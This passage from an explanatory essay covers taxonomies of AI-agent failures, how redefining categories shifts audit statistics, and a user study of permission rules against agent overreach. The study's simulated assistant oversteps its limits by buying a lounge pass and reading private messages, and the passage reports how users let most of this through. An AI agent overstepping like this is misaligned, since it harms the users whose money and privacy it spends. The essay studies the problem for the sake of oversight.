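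Reviewers can also split or merge existing categories. In Act-ONOMY's last major revision before publication, "generating" became a sub-action of "reasoning". A researcher who compared results from before and after this change could easily conclude that agents had started to reason more.

Dong and colleagues needed a more drastic revision when they adapted MAST, the taxonomy of failures in groups of cooperating agents, to a single agent that operates a computer through its screen. MAST's gaps in coverage were already known, but the new subject also required changes to many of its existing categories.

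| MAST category | Decision | Category for computer-use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | Kept | Specification violation |
| Stopping too early | Kept | Premature stop |
| Disobeying the role specification | Removed | None, since there is only one agent |
| Repeating steps | Reinterpreted and split | Planning loop, or repetition that ignores feedback |
| Breakdowns in communication between agents | Reinterpreted | Loss of information from earlier steps |
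| Mismatch between reasoning and action | Reinterpreted and split | Choosing the wrong place on the screen, or misusing a tool |

The team split repetition by its cause. An agent that cannot think of another strategy has a planning problem, while one that has a workable plan but does not notice that its clicks have no effect has a feedback problem. In one attempt, an agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Of the 122 genuine failures, 36 were repetition that ignored feedback and 20 were planning loops, a sizeable difference that a single category would have hidden.

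It is less certain whether coders can reliably see this difference. Agreement between the two language models had a kappa of 0.71 on whether the benchmark's verdict was right, but only 0.41 on the type of failure. The team also did not test whether the two kinds of repetition need different repairs. For example, one might need an alert when the screen has not changed, and the other might need help with planning.

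Reinterpreting a category can be riskier than removing it, because reinterpretation assumes that two different things are alike. An agent that forgets what it read ten steps ago resembles a team whose members fail to pass on a message. But only two of the 122 failures went into the category for lost information, so the audit provides little evidence that the comparison is useful.

### What revision does to the statistics

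When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, the number of planets in the solar system fell from nine to eight, though the solar system itself had not changed. Redefining a category of AI action can change a company's safety figures in the same way, but it is harder to notice that only the definition has changed.

Suppose an auditor examines 200 of an agent's actions and finds 30 violations under version 1 of a codebook. Version 2 then moves cases with ambiguous instructions to a new category, "misunderstanding". In the next quarter, the auditor finds 24 violations in another 200 actions.

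| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 30 of 200 (15%) | 21 of 200 (10.5%) |
| Second quarter | Not coded | 24 of 200 (12%) |

Under version 2, 9 of the original 30 violations count as misunderstandings, so the comparable rate for the first quarter is 10.5%, not 15%. The rate has therefore risen by 1.5 percentage points, to 12%. A report that used only the figures available at the time would instead show a fall of 3 points, because the new definition lowers the rate by 4.5 points.

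The rise could easily be due to chance, since it amounts to three violations and the margin of error on the change is about six points either way. So the auditor can't be confident that the agent has become worse, but has no grounds for reporting an improvement.

The auditor should normally recode all 200 actions, because a new definition can add actions to the category as well as remove them. Recoding only the 30 violations would be enough if version 2 only removed actions. If recoding all 200 is impractical, the auditor could recode the 30 violations and a random sample of the other 170 to estimate the number of violations under version 2.

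Recoding also requires the old traces, including any evidence the new definition depends on. If a language model does the coding, the auditor should use the same model for both quarters, because otherwise a change of coder could look like a change in the agent. This will not always be possible, because companies retire their models. Gao and colleagues mention this as a threat to reproducing their own results.

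### When users set the rules

People can have a say in the rules that apply to a set of categories without having a say in the categories themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such an arrangement in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

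One group had to approve or refuse every action. In the second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the user. People in the third group chose in advance whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

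| Method | People | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| Review by a model | 44 | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. The gap between rules and review by a model was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some people for the rules group later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave similar results.

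The rules were weak mainly because people left most decisions open. They chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about overreach, they approved it 67% of the time. Of the 148 acts of overreach that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 individually, and rules allowed the other 15 to run automatically. The study cannot show why this group approved so much. It was also a simulation, so nobody could lose real money or privacy.

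The categories may have been part of the problem. Before the simulation, Yan asked everyone about two examples from each category, and the people who later set rules answered differently for the two in 66 of 140 cases. In three of the categories, one example was an action the user had requested or that a request required, while the other was the assistant's own idea. Many people probably cared more about this difference than about whether the action involved spending or deleting. If so, the categories were a poor guide to what these people wanted.

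Five actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically in the rules group. The assistant searched the inbox for trip confirmations, added the trip to the calendar, corrected the time of a calendar event, looked up the journey time to the airport, and drafted an itinerary. All five were needed for the day's tasks, so letting them run did no harm here.

This default could be dangerous in real use. An assistant that moved a calendar event to the wrong time could make someone miss a flight, and none of the four rules would have prevented it. The boundary of "private information" is also debatable, since it covered reading private messages but not searching the inbox. Yan's separate prototype for real tools asks the user whenever no rule applies, which is a safer default.

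### Who can appeal

People in Yan's study could refuse an action when the assistant asked, but they could not add a fifth category or move the inbox search into "private information". They still reported feeling in control, about as much as people in the other two groups. Other people affected by the rules, such as those who had exchanged private messages with a participant, would have had no say in them.

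Act-ONOMY gives more people a way to object, since anyone who can use GitHub can propose a change. This works well for an engineer who has found a missing category, but much less well for someone who questions the authors' standing, because the authors would decide on that complaint. A dissatisfied user can keep a private version, but that is little help if their employer or insurer has adopted the official one.

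Developers who dispute a benchmark's verdict that their agent failed are more likely to get a fair hearing if the records of the agent's runs are public. Dong and colleagues could identify wrong verdicts only because the benchmarks' agent runs were available, with screenshots. They did not examine runs that were judged successful. Developers have little reason to appeal against an undeserved success, so somebody else would have to check those runs.

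The gym member who lost a place on a waiting list to someone else's agent is in the weakest position. They did not choose the agent, have no access to the trace, and might not know that software was involved. People affected by agents could have a say in the categories, as Brigandt suggests for psychiatric patients. For example, they could help write a codebook before anyone uses it.

They would also need a way to object afterwards. They would need to see the relevant part of the trace to dispute a label, and a reviewer who had not written the definition to dispute a definition. If a complaint about a definition succeeded, coders would have to recode the earlier cases too, because the old definition may have affected people who never learned that they could object.
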